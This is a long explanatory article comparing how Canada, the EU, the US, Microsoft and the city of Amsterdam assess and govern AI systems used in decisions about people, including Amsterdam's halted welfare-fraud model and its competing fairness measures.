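One assessment on the government's open data site covers a machine-learning model that Employment and Social Development Canada runs for employment insurance. The model looks for claims that officers don't need to recalculate because the result would stay the same. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model, the department says the system analyses large data sets to categorise, process and triage.

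The raw impact score is 30 and the mitigation score is 29. These are 24% and 63% of the maximums on the earlier scale (126 risk points and 46 mitigation points), and 18% and 39% on the current scale. Both mitigation percentages are below the 80% needed for a deduction, so the current score is also 30 and the system is at Level I on either scale. Three more risk points would have put it at Level II on the earlier scale.

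At Level I, the department doesn't need a peer review, a notice to claimants or a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's study of how a measure affects people of different sexes, ages, backgrounds and abilities. The department describes safeguards of its own: a separate branch reviews contentious issues that claimants haven't declared, staff give priority to active claims, and officers recalculate a file if the claimant asks about it.

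That last safeguard depends on the claimant suspecting a mistake. If the model wrongly predicts that nothing would change, a claimant may keep receiving too little money, and at this level the department does not have to tell claimants that software sorted their file. The low level is defensible, since officers can correct such an error once they know about it. But no reviewer was required at this score, and one would probably have asked how officers would find out about these errors.

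### When a department must redo it

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, and publishes the second version. After that, it must review the assessment on a schedule it sets itself and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, operate in a fast-changing environment, or are at Level III or IV.

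The Government of Canada's examples of changes that count include better analytical capabilities, a different population of clients, and use of the system, by the same or another department, for a related or completely different service. Security patches, routine maintenance, a move to a different host, and retraining that has no significant effect on how the model works don't count. If the invented call centre were a federal department, using coaching scores to choose whom to dismiss would be a change of scope. Retraining is harder to judge because someone has to compare the old and new models to know whether the effect was significant, and a team that regards retraining as routine may never do so.

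Some published records change. The border agency's assessment of its Remote Reporting programme on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* dates from November 2024, and the agency modified the record in February 2026. The change may be a new assessment or only a corrected typing error, so the dates alone don't show how often departments reassess.

### What the fourth review changed

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes were meant to increase transparency, strengthen senior officials' accountability, improve testing and monitoring, and make the directive consistent with other policies. The questionnaire grew from 85 questions to 106, with more room for written explanations. The area about the system itself grew from one question worth no points to nine questions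 worth 17 points. Departments could keep using the old version until the end of 2025.

The review's proposals were in some ways more ambitious. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat suggested that an assistant deputy minister, the senior official who runs the programme, approve each assessment. The current tool lists approval as a requirement when a department updates an assessment. The Secretariat also wanted the official to send it a signed summary before launch, confirming that the system complied with the directive.

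Under another proposal, departments would keep a record of complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use it to find and correct problems. An assessor could also use such a record to compare predicted consequences with real ones, which was not possible in the workshop experiments.

The Secretariat also proposed to define uses that the government should reject outright. Its examples included inferring people's emotions to judge their skills or the risk they pose, and taking police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. It planned to put the list in a different directive, on service and digital matters. A ban would rule out some uses entirely, which the questionnaire doesn't do. The government's summary of the June 2025 changes doesn't mention a ban.

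### What departments have published

Departments were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a *Globe and Mail* report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. Some years later, when Parliament was considering an AI law for the private sector, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reported that 18 assessments had been published.

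In November 2025 the government released a register of its AI systems, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Dividing 18 by 409 does not give a compliance rate, because the register includes chatbots, translation tools and other systems that support no administrative decision. Only 39% of the entries were in production, and 86% of the systems were for internal use, though some of those help officers with decisions about the public and so would be in scope. Without a list of the systems that needed an assessment, nobody outside the government can calculate the share that got one.

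The register also has gaps. It covers only 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government, and 24.4% of its entries don't specify what data the system uses. Few entries explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise a failure, and many describe tasks that are bound to produce errors, such as classification, without mentioning uncertainty. Das and colleagues argue that this presents AI as reliable tooling when it should be presented as decision-making that people can contest. They read the entries but did not observe the systems at work, so a department may well train its staff without mentioning it in the register. The government assembled the register from existing documents, including the published impact assessments, and describes it as an early version.

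The study of visa applications comes closer to testing the questionnaire. The immigration department uses a system that sorts temporary resident visa applications by risk, which affects how officers process them. Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared the department's assessment and a National Research Council peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

The official documents describe the procedure as uniform and transparent, with limited effects. Applicants worked out the likely criteria by comparing their cases. Their experience depended on their position in the international visa system, and long waits were a harm in themselves and affected families and plans. Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment doesn't adequately capture this harm. They also point out that most of the questionnaire offers predefined answers, often yes or no or a position on a scale.

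People who post about visas on Reddit are probably not typical applicants, and they can't know whether the triage system, Chinook or an overworked officer caused a delay. The finding about waiting is still useful because it identifies a consequence that a fixed list can miss. An omission in a government-wide questionnaire recurs in every department that fills it in until a review corrects it, whereas a workshop team's oversight affects only one system.

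It is less clear how consistently departments answer. Research Money reported an early criticism that the impact score leaves room for interpretation, and some of the wording the Secretariat has since proposed illustrates this. In one draft question, officials rate the effect on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, using four options from little impact to very high impact. Two careful officials could easily choose different options. To measure how much answers vary, researchers would have to have several teams assess the same system and compare the impact levels they reach, which neither study by Das and colleagues was designed to do.

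### Departments that score themselves

The official responsible for the assessment is normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that will use the software. That person may have promised savings, and a lower level means fewer reviewers, less training and an earlier launch. NIST, by contrast, advises keeping such decisions away from anyone with a stake in them. An official can produce a low score without lying, by resolving each doubtful answer in the project's favour. In the heating-grant example, a single point was decisive.

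Defenders of the questionnaire can point out that anyone can read the published answers before the automated system starts work, and the visa study shows that outsiders do read them and find faults. But readers can't check a ticked box without the evidence behind it, which the Secretariat asks departments to have ready on request. The directive as it stood before the 2025 amendments also set no period for public comment, so an objection might come after the launch.

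Peer review is a stronger check where it applies. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, it is compulsory for Levels II, III and IV. But the department's own score determines whether a review takes place. A system wrongly scored at Level I does not have to be reviewed, although a reviewer might notice if one scored at Level II belongs at Level III. The department also picks the reviewer, who at Level II can be a single contractor. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed stating explicitly that reviewers should examine the impact assessment as well as the system, which would help at the upper levels. For Level I, an outside check of a few randomly chosen assessments each year would probably help more, and it would cost little.

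The remaining argument for the questionnaire is that its scores can be compared across departments. Every department answers the same questions with the same weights, so if two departments run similar systems and one scores 20% and the other 55%, someone can ask why. Such differences are much harder to see in free-form assessments. Comparisons over time are less reliable because a raw score of 60 was 48% of the maximum on the earlier scale and is 36% on the current one.

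Self-scoring therefore matters most at the bottom of the scale, where no one outside the department has to review the assessment. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, reports that the Treasury Board is giving low-impact systems more flexibility to encourage compliance. More departments may then complete the questionnaire, but they will have even more reason to want a low score.

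### The European and American versions

The European Union has a similar requirement but does not score the answers. Article 27 of its AI Act, *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before organisations first use certain high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, the specific risks to those people, the human oversight, and what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. They must then notify the national market surveillance authority of the results, and update the assessment when any of these details change.

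Article 27 is not yet in force. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Council of the European Union adopted amendments to the Act on 29 June 2026. For the systems that Article 27 covers, the amendments postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The European assessment has no score, so a deployer can't avoid a safeguard by gaining one more point. But the deployer also has no fixed scale to compare itself with, and it still assesses itself. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU argues in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) that authorities should examine the assessments before harm occurs instead of waiting for complaints, and that people need a way to challenge the results. It adds that public participation will require extra money. A regulator that only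 files the notifications would be a weaker check than a Canadian peer reviewer.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It divides systems into high-impact ones and the rest. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Canada's test is wider. It covers a system that produces a score for an officer to read alongside other evidence, which the US test might not.

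Agencies must follow minimum practices for high-impact systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The impact assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who didn't work on the system, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements.

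However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget. An American official who wanted to remove the human decision-maker from the heating-grant software would therefore have to give a reason and be named as responsible, whereas in Canada a questionnaire score could allow the removal without anyone having to defend it.

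## Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft also sorts proposed uses of AI with a questionnaire. The answers determine which rules apply and who reviews the case, but they aren't added up into a score. If a use could seriously affect people, specialists in the company's Sensitive Uses programme set conditions or advise against the project. Microsoft publishes case studies and yearly counts, but not how often a review ends in refusal.

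### From registration to review

According to *Responsible AI* (2026), by Microsoft's IT department, an engineering team at the company registers a new AI system in an internal tool during the design phase. The team enters what the system does, which division is building it and which "champion" should review it. Champions are employees with extra training who advise the teams around them. Some answers, such as a plan to publish the tool outside the company, add requirements. Before launch, the team completes a much more thorough release assessment and documents the data, possible harms and mitigations. Experts from security, privacy and the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, also review any system that uses generative AI or has a sensitive use.

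Microsoft recently simplified how it sorts generative AI products, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Employees answer a small set of factual questions, and a tool assigns the requirements. The company doesn't list the questions, but factual ones have the advantage that an engineer who can't judge whether a product threatens human rights can still say whether it remembers earlier conversations. A wrong answer could still lead to too light a review, and Microsoft has added quality checks on the sorting.

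A system goes to the Sensitive Uses team if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria:

- It could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities. An example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might.
- It could restrict or undermine people's human rights. Cameras with computer vision in public spaces, for instance, could restrict the right to assembly.

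Meeting any one criterion is enough to require a report, so good answers elsewhere can't offset a threat to someone's rights, unlike in Canada's scored questionnaire. The criteria also cover misuse, so in the invented call centre example, an assessor who foresaw the dismissals would have had to report the coaching software.

The specialists have backgrounds in fields such as engineering, cybersecurity, law, social science and international relations, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). They can also consult a wider panel with expertise in human rights and privacy. They end their review by giving the product team requirements, which often go beyond the company's general rules.

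Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training unit, describes how an older version of the process escalated difficult cases. The champion gathered the facts and looked for a past case to follow. If there was none, the champion took the case to a working group of Aether, the company's advisory committee on AI. The working group could pass it to the full committee, and senior leaders decided novel cases with a high impact. Today the senior body is the Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and chief technology officer. It meets quarterly to oversee the whole programme, but Microsoft doesn't say which individual cases, if any, reach it.

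Microsoft's specialists are separate from the product team, unlike the Canadian officials who score their own software. But they work for the company that hopes to sell the product, and they depend on someone, possibly a salesperson who wants to close the deal, to report the case.

### Restricted and unsupported uses

When Microsoft teams deploy another company's AI application, they first check whether the use is restricted. Microsoft states that deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed", so no conditions are set for them. The Office of Responsible AI defines the categories and updates them periodically.

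The EU's bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025. Microsoft says it prepared by creating new restricted uses to match the bans and surveying its engineering teams to find existing systems that might break them. The survey questions are now part of the internal tool, so teams answer them for every new system. Microsoft also changed its contracts, and its code of conduct for business customers now expressly forbids social scoring.

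Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines restricted uses more loosely, as uses "subject to specific restrictions", so some may be limited rather than banned. It also describes unsupported uses, foreseeable uses that the system was not built or tested for or that Microsoft recommends customers avoid. Customers receive advice about these uses but may ignore it.

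### A police request with two answers

The training unit describes a request from a law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and confirming prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. The working group considered each purpose separately.

Microsoft declined to support the traffic stops because it judged that neither the technology nor the conditions around it were mature enough to limit the harm from mistakes. A false match at the roadside can lead to a wrongful arrest, and Microsoft cites research showing that such systems misidentify women and members of minorities more often. After Microsoft explained this, the agency dropped the idea.

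The group allowed a trial version for the two prison uses, on condition that people kept appropriate control over the system, the agency trained the staff who worked with it, and both sides exchanged feedback. The agency also had to come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. That last condition is a review trigger written for one customer, and it works only if the customer remembers it and complies.

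Biometric Update reports that Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition through body-worn and dashboard cameras on patrol. Microsoft called that use "premature" too, so this may well be the same case. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* now forbids any use of the service by or for a US police department. It also forbids police anywhere from using live face recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft can therefore refuse similar requests without a review. These rules would also exclude a police use that a careful review might have found acceptable, but they are much harder for a salesperson to argue with.

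### What the case numbers leave out

The Sensitive Uses team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them, nearly a quarter, arrived between July 2025 and June 2026, or about nine a week. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, or systems with similar autonomy. Nearly 30%, or roughly 130, involved systems built for particular customers. Nearly 21% of these custom systems were for healthcare and life sciences, and 10% were for financial services. In the same year, Microsoft also conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Microsoft doesn't say how many cases are in both counts.

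A growing number of cases doesn't necessarily mean that more of Microsoft's AI is dangerous. Copilot Cowork, for example, is an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings within a user's Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft says it qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities, although arranging a meeting doesn't obviously threaten anyone's rights, safety or opportunities. Its safeguards are still relevant to such threats, since it asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission, and refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. But if agents now qualify almost automatically, the number of cases will rise as Microsoft builds more of them.

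Microsoft doesn't say in its 2026 report how many of the 450 cases it refused, restricted, changed or approved as submitted. It says in the training unit that it has sometimes advised teams not to proceed, but not how often. The published figures would be the same whether reviewers refused 3 cases and demanded changes in 40, or refused 30 and demanded changes in 400. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures whether the programme is a formality or a serious constraint.

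Even a count of refusals would need interpretation. A low count might mean that reviewers are lenient, or that champions talk teams out of bad ideas before anyone submits them. It's also unclear how to count the police request, since Microsoft declined one part, the customer then withdrew it, and the rest went ahead with conditions. A table of outcomes would be more informative, especially if it listed the most common conditions and how many approved systems later caused a harm that the review had missed. Microsoft could publish this table without naming customers.

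The figures also do not cover cases that nobody submitted. To estimate how many there are, someone would have to check a random sample of unreviewed systems against the three criteria.

### Copilot Health

People ask Microsoft's consumer products more than 50 million health questions a day. Copilot Health is a separate space within the Copilot chatbot where users can combine such questions with their medical records and data from wearable devices. Because health information is sensitive, the product went through a Sensitive Uses review.

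The product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified several risks, and Microsoft describes two: an answer might not be based on credible sources, and the chatbot might answer before it had enough information. A user who mentions calf pain, for example, may not think to add that they recently took a long-haul flight, which would make a blood clot more likely. An answer about strained muscles could then be dangerous for that person, even if it was accurate in general.

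The team ran large-scale automated tests that clinicians and safety experts helped design. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Testers also tried to provoke failures in unusual situations.

To improve the sources, the team used a framework from the US National Academy of Medicine for judging how credible a source of health information is. The chatbot also shows answers written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. To fill in missing information, the team designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent, about details such as how long a symptom has lasted.

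In May 2026, Microsoft released the product to selected users in the United States aged 18 and over, who matched the population in the team's user research. Limiting the release to the population that research covered was sensible. But Microsoft says it released the product gradually to gather feedback and make it more useful, which is a different aim from finding out whether it harms anyone.

The published account also contains no test results, such as how often the chatbot missed an emergency, and doesn't say what result would have stopped the launch or what would justify a wider one. Both risks it describes concern the quality of answers, but a clear, well-sourced answer might still persuade someone to put off seeing a doctor. To find out, the team would have to follow what users do after the conversation.

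Microsoft published more evidence about an earlier case, Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. Safeguards from the Sensitive Uses review include keeping the feature off by default and requiring a radiologist to approve each draft before it enters a patient's record. More than 100 radiologists tried it on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of the later public preview, according to Microsoft, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits at most. These rates don't measure accuracy, because a hurried radiologist may approve a wrong draft. The missing test results matter more for Copilot Health, because it answers the person with the sore calf directly, while a professional sees each Smart Impression draft before it can affect a patient.

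### Keeping the rules current

Reviewers compare each system with the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that turns Microsoft's six AI principles into requirements. The principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and published a 27-page revision in June 2022 (Fortune, 2022). The company added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and guidance on subjects such as memory and agents in 2024 and 2025.

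In the year before its 2026 report, Microsoft rewrote the whole Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws to test whether the new structure would last. The Standard now has core requirements, which always apply, and scenario requirements, which apply only in particular cases, such as agents or the most capable models. In *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, explains that the scenario requirements can change as capabilities and risks do. Microsoft can therefore revise its rules for agents without revisiting its other rules.

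The new Sensitive Interactions Policy, one set of scenario requirements, covers systems that hold open-ended conversations, remember users and adapt to them from one session to the next. Teams must use techniques that prevent the system from behaving like a person, and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can also build up over time.

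Microsoft launched its Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to study new capabilities that may not fit any existing scenario, such as memory and agents that operate a computer. The programme gives engineers guidance before a formal policy exists, and that guidance can later become part of the Standard.

The Standard also has its first chapter for deployers, which applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application for its own staff or on its websites and in its products. The team reads the developer's documentation, evaluates the intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and records the residual risk with its reasons for going ahead. It may also consider how the application could change people's work or roles. Microsoft's own applications remain under the chapter for developers even when its employees use them.

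Central rules are harder to apply in a company whose units run themselves. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) studied a global enterprise with more than 50 business units in sectors such as retail and hospitality. A central charter formally applied to all of them, but much of the central guidance was advisory and short on detail, and the enterprise was still working out how to check compliance. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others looked only at performance. There was often no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and a unit might deal with an incident without telling the others. The paper recommends a few minimum rules for all units, with shared tools from the centre and local responsibility for applying them. The study relied on interviews and documents and did not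 examine the AI systems themselves, and five of its nine authors work at the luxury group LVMH. Still, it involved outside researchers, whereas most of what is known about Microsoft's programme comes from Microsoft, which may partly explain why that programme appears more orderly.

After release, Microsoft relies on logs, automated detection, user feedback and outside reports. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. In one incident, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in other logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed the flaw.

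Most of this monitoring looks for attacks and faults. It is less likely to catch a customer who uses a working product for a new purpose, which was the problem with the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

### Withdrawing emotion inference

Microsoft has also reassessed a product already in use. Its Face API let other companies' software submit a picture of a face and receive an analysis, including a guess at the person's emotions. On 21 June 2022, as it aligned its products with the revised Standard, Microsoft announced that it would retire the emotion feature. It also retired the features that inferred gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup.

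The company had worked with internal and outside researchers to weigh the benefits and limitations. They raised privacy concerns about inferring emotions and found no agreed definition of an emotion, and no link between facial expressions and feelings that held across uses, regions and groups of people. The European Commission later gave a similar scientific reason for the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. Microsoft was also concerned that customers could use the inferred attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

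Microsoft closed these features to new customers at once but let existing customers use them until 30 June 2023, which gave them time to rebuild their software. The delay also meant that, for another year, people could be judged on inferences that Microsoft no longer considered sound enough to sell to new customers.

Microsoft kept its face recognition service, which matches a face to an identity, but required customers to apply for access and describe their use. Existing customers had a year to get approval. According to Fortune, Uber used the technology to check that the driver matched the account on file. Microsoft could assess a specific purpose like this, but had much less to assess with a general-purpose emotion detector, because the same output could be used in a game or by a recruiter.

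Microsoft kept the retired features for its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to people who are blind or have low vision. The inferences are no more reliable in these products, but Microsoft controls how the app uses them, and a blind user who hears that a friend seems to be smiling can ask the friend.

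## Amsterdam's abandoned model for checking welfare applications

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city worked hard to make it fair, but dropped it after a live pilot. Unlike Microsoft, the city let outsiders study the results. It gave several versions of the model to the journalists of Lighthouse Reports, who published an investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw in June 2025. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that such independent evaluations of AI systems used by governments are rare.

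### What the city wanted from the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and may pass it to an investigator. The investigator can request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the initial selection of applications from caseworkers, so that it would investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases.

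The city knew that such projects could go badly wrong. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In 2020, a court had ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it didn't strike a fair balance between fraud detection and privacy, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025).

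In *Researchworthiness*, its entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city names equal treatment, effectiveness and proportionality (fewer needless investigations) as the advantages of the new approach. It also wanted staff to see which data had led to a flag, so it used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual features. In an internal document, the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

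The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age. The city also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. The city trained these employees not to trust the model too readily.

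The city carried out assessments of data protection, human rights, information security and the AI's general impact. It also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

### The objections of welfare recipients

City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design work had begun. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. Two more meetings followed, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

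Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises the objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor for fraud. It also thought the city was invading applicants' privacy more than necessary, given how few irregularities there were. In its letter, it put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. It also objected that the city used algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

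The city removed age and reduced the number of features in response to the council's advice, but it continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

The objection about proportionality was serious, though, and it concerned a value the city itself had adopted. The city and the council meant different things by proportionality. The city compared the model with its caseworkers and asked which would investigate fewer people needlessly. The council weighed the number of people whose data the city would process against the number of frauds it could hope to find. Removing age from the model didn't settle that disagreement. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application, so the model would put the data to a new use without widening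 the check.

Events supported the complaint about democratic control. The elected city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong.

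The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by all applicants in that group. By this measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

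In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for this original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
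| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests the opposite, since flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The figures also imply that staff had judged about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones to be worth investigating. When rates differ between groups like this, a model that is fair by one measure will often be unfair by another.

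Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 100 applications contain errors worth investigating, and in group B, 200 do. A hypothetical model finds 60% of these applications in each group and wrongly flags 60 people in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 60 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 60 | 60 |
| False positive share (wrong flags / all applicants) | 6% | 6% |
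| Precision (correct flags / all flags) | 60 / 120 = 50% | 120 / 180 = 67% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags / applicants who needed no investigation) | 60 / 900 = 6.7% | 60 / 800 = 7.5% |

This model is perfectly fair by Amsterdam's measure, but its flags are wrong half the time in group A and a third of the time in group B. Lowering group B's precision (the share of flags that are correct) to 50% would mean wrongly flagging 120 people there instead of 60, and raising group A's to 67% would mean cutting the wrong flags there to 30. Either way, the model would wrongly flag people in group B twice as often as people in group A.

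The model could equalise both measures if it found only 60 of the 200 faulty applications in group B, but it would then miss 70% of faulty applications in group B and 40% in group A. Unless it never flags anyone wrongly, the model therefore cannot equalise both measures and also find the same proportion of faulty applications in each group.

Calculation can't determine which of these inequalities is worst. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because needless investigations can harm people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected equal precision as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. But a flagged person in group A could fairly complain that the city investigates people like her on weaker grounds, and someone concerned mainly with public money might care most about the errors the model missed. After the childcare benefits scandal, a Dutch city had a reasonable political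 case for giving priority to preventing wrongful suspicion of migrants.

All these measures also depend on staff's judgement of which applications deserved an investigation, which the city admitted was subjective. If staff were stricter with one group, its members would seem to make more errors, and many of the model's wrong flags against them would count as correct.

### Reweighting the training data

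The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model didn't receive anyone's nationality, but some of its 15 features could still be correlated with nationality. To reduce the effect of any such correlation, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from non-Western applicants. Among applications that had not deserved one, it did the reverse. Features common among non-Western applicants therefore became weaker evidence of a faulty application.

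By the city's measure, this worked. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants almost equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

However, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially after the reweighting. The original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city hadn't noticed this because its bias analysis didn't cover whether applicants had children.

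Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. A city can keep testing smaller groups, but the results become less reliable with fewer people in each.

### The live pilot

The city then piloted the model on new applicants, this time with real consequences. The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The model assessed nearly 1,600 applications.

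The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'.

Lighthouse Reports have a plausible explanation for the extra flags. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate how many applications are faulty. The cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and nobody has established the cause.

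Chance may explain part of the gap between women and men. At the caseworkers' usual rate of 7%, 1,600 applications would produce about 112 flags, perhaps 60 of them wrong. If equal numbers of men and women applied, a gap of 22% would mean about 33 wrongly flagged women and 27 men. The real numbers were higher because the model flagged more people than that, but a difference of this size could still be partly accidental.

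The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation showed that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The contradiction may come from what the model was compared with. Lighthouse Reports say that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could compare its results only with those from earlier applicants. MIT Technology Review, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse Reports are right, the pilot lacked the simplest test of whether the model was an improvement, which is to have the model and caseworkers judge the same applications separately.

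Even so, the pilot revealed problems that the earlier assessments had missed. The advisers had approved the project, and the tests on older applications had looked good. If the city had gone straight from those tests to full use, the model would have screened every applicant in Amsterdam before anyone knew that the correction hadn't lasted.

### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city end the project instead. He argued that the model would always carry a risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk.

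Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and it couldn't be certain that the model met this condition. The elected council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The process arguably worked. The city set a condition, tested the model on a limited number of people, and stopped when it failed, even though the city had spent years on the project and its staff wanted to continue. De Koning described the approach as seeing "if it was going to work" rather than assuming that it must. The harm was small compared with that of the childcare benefits scandal.

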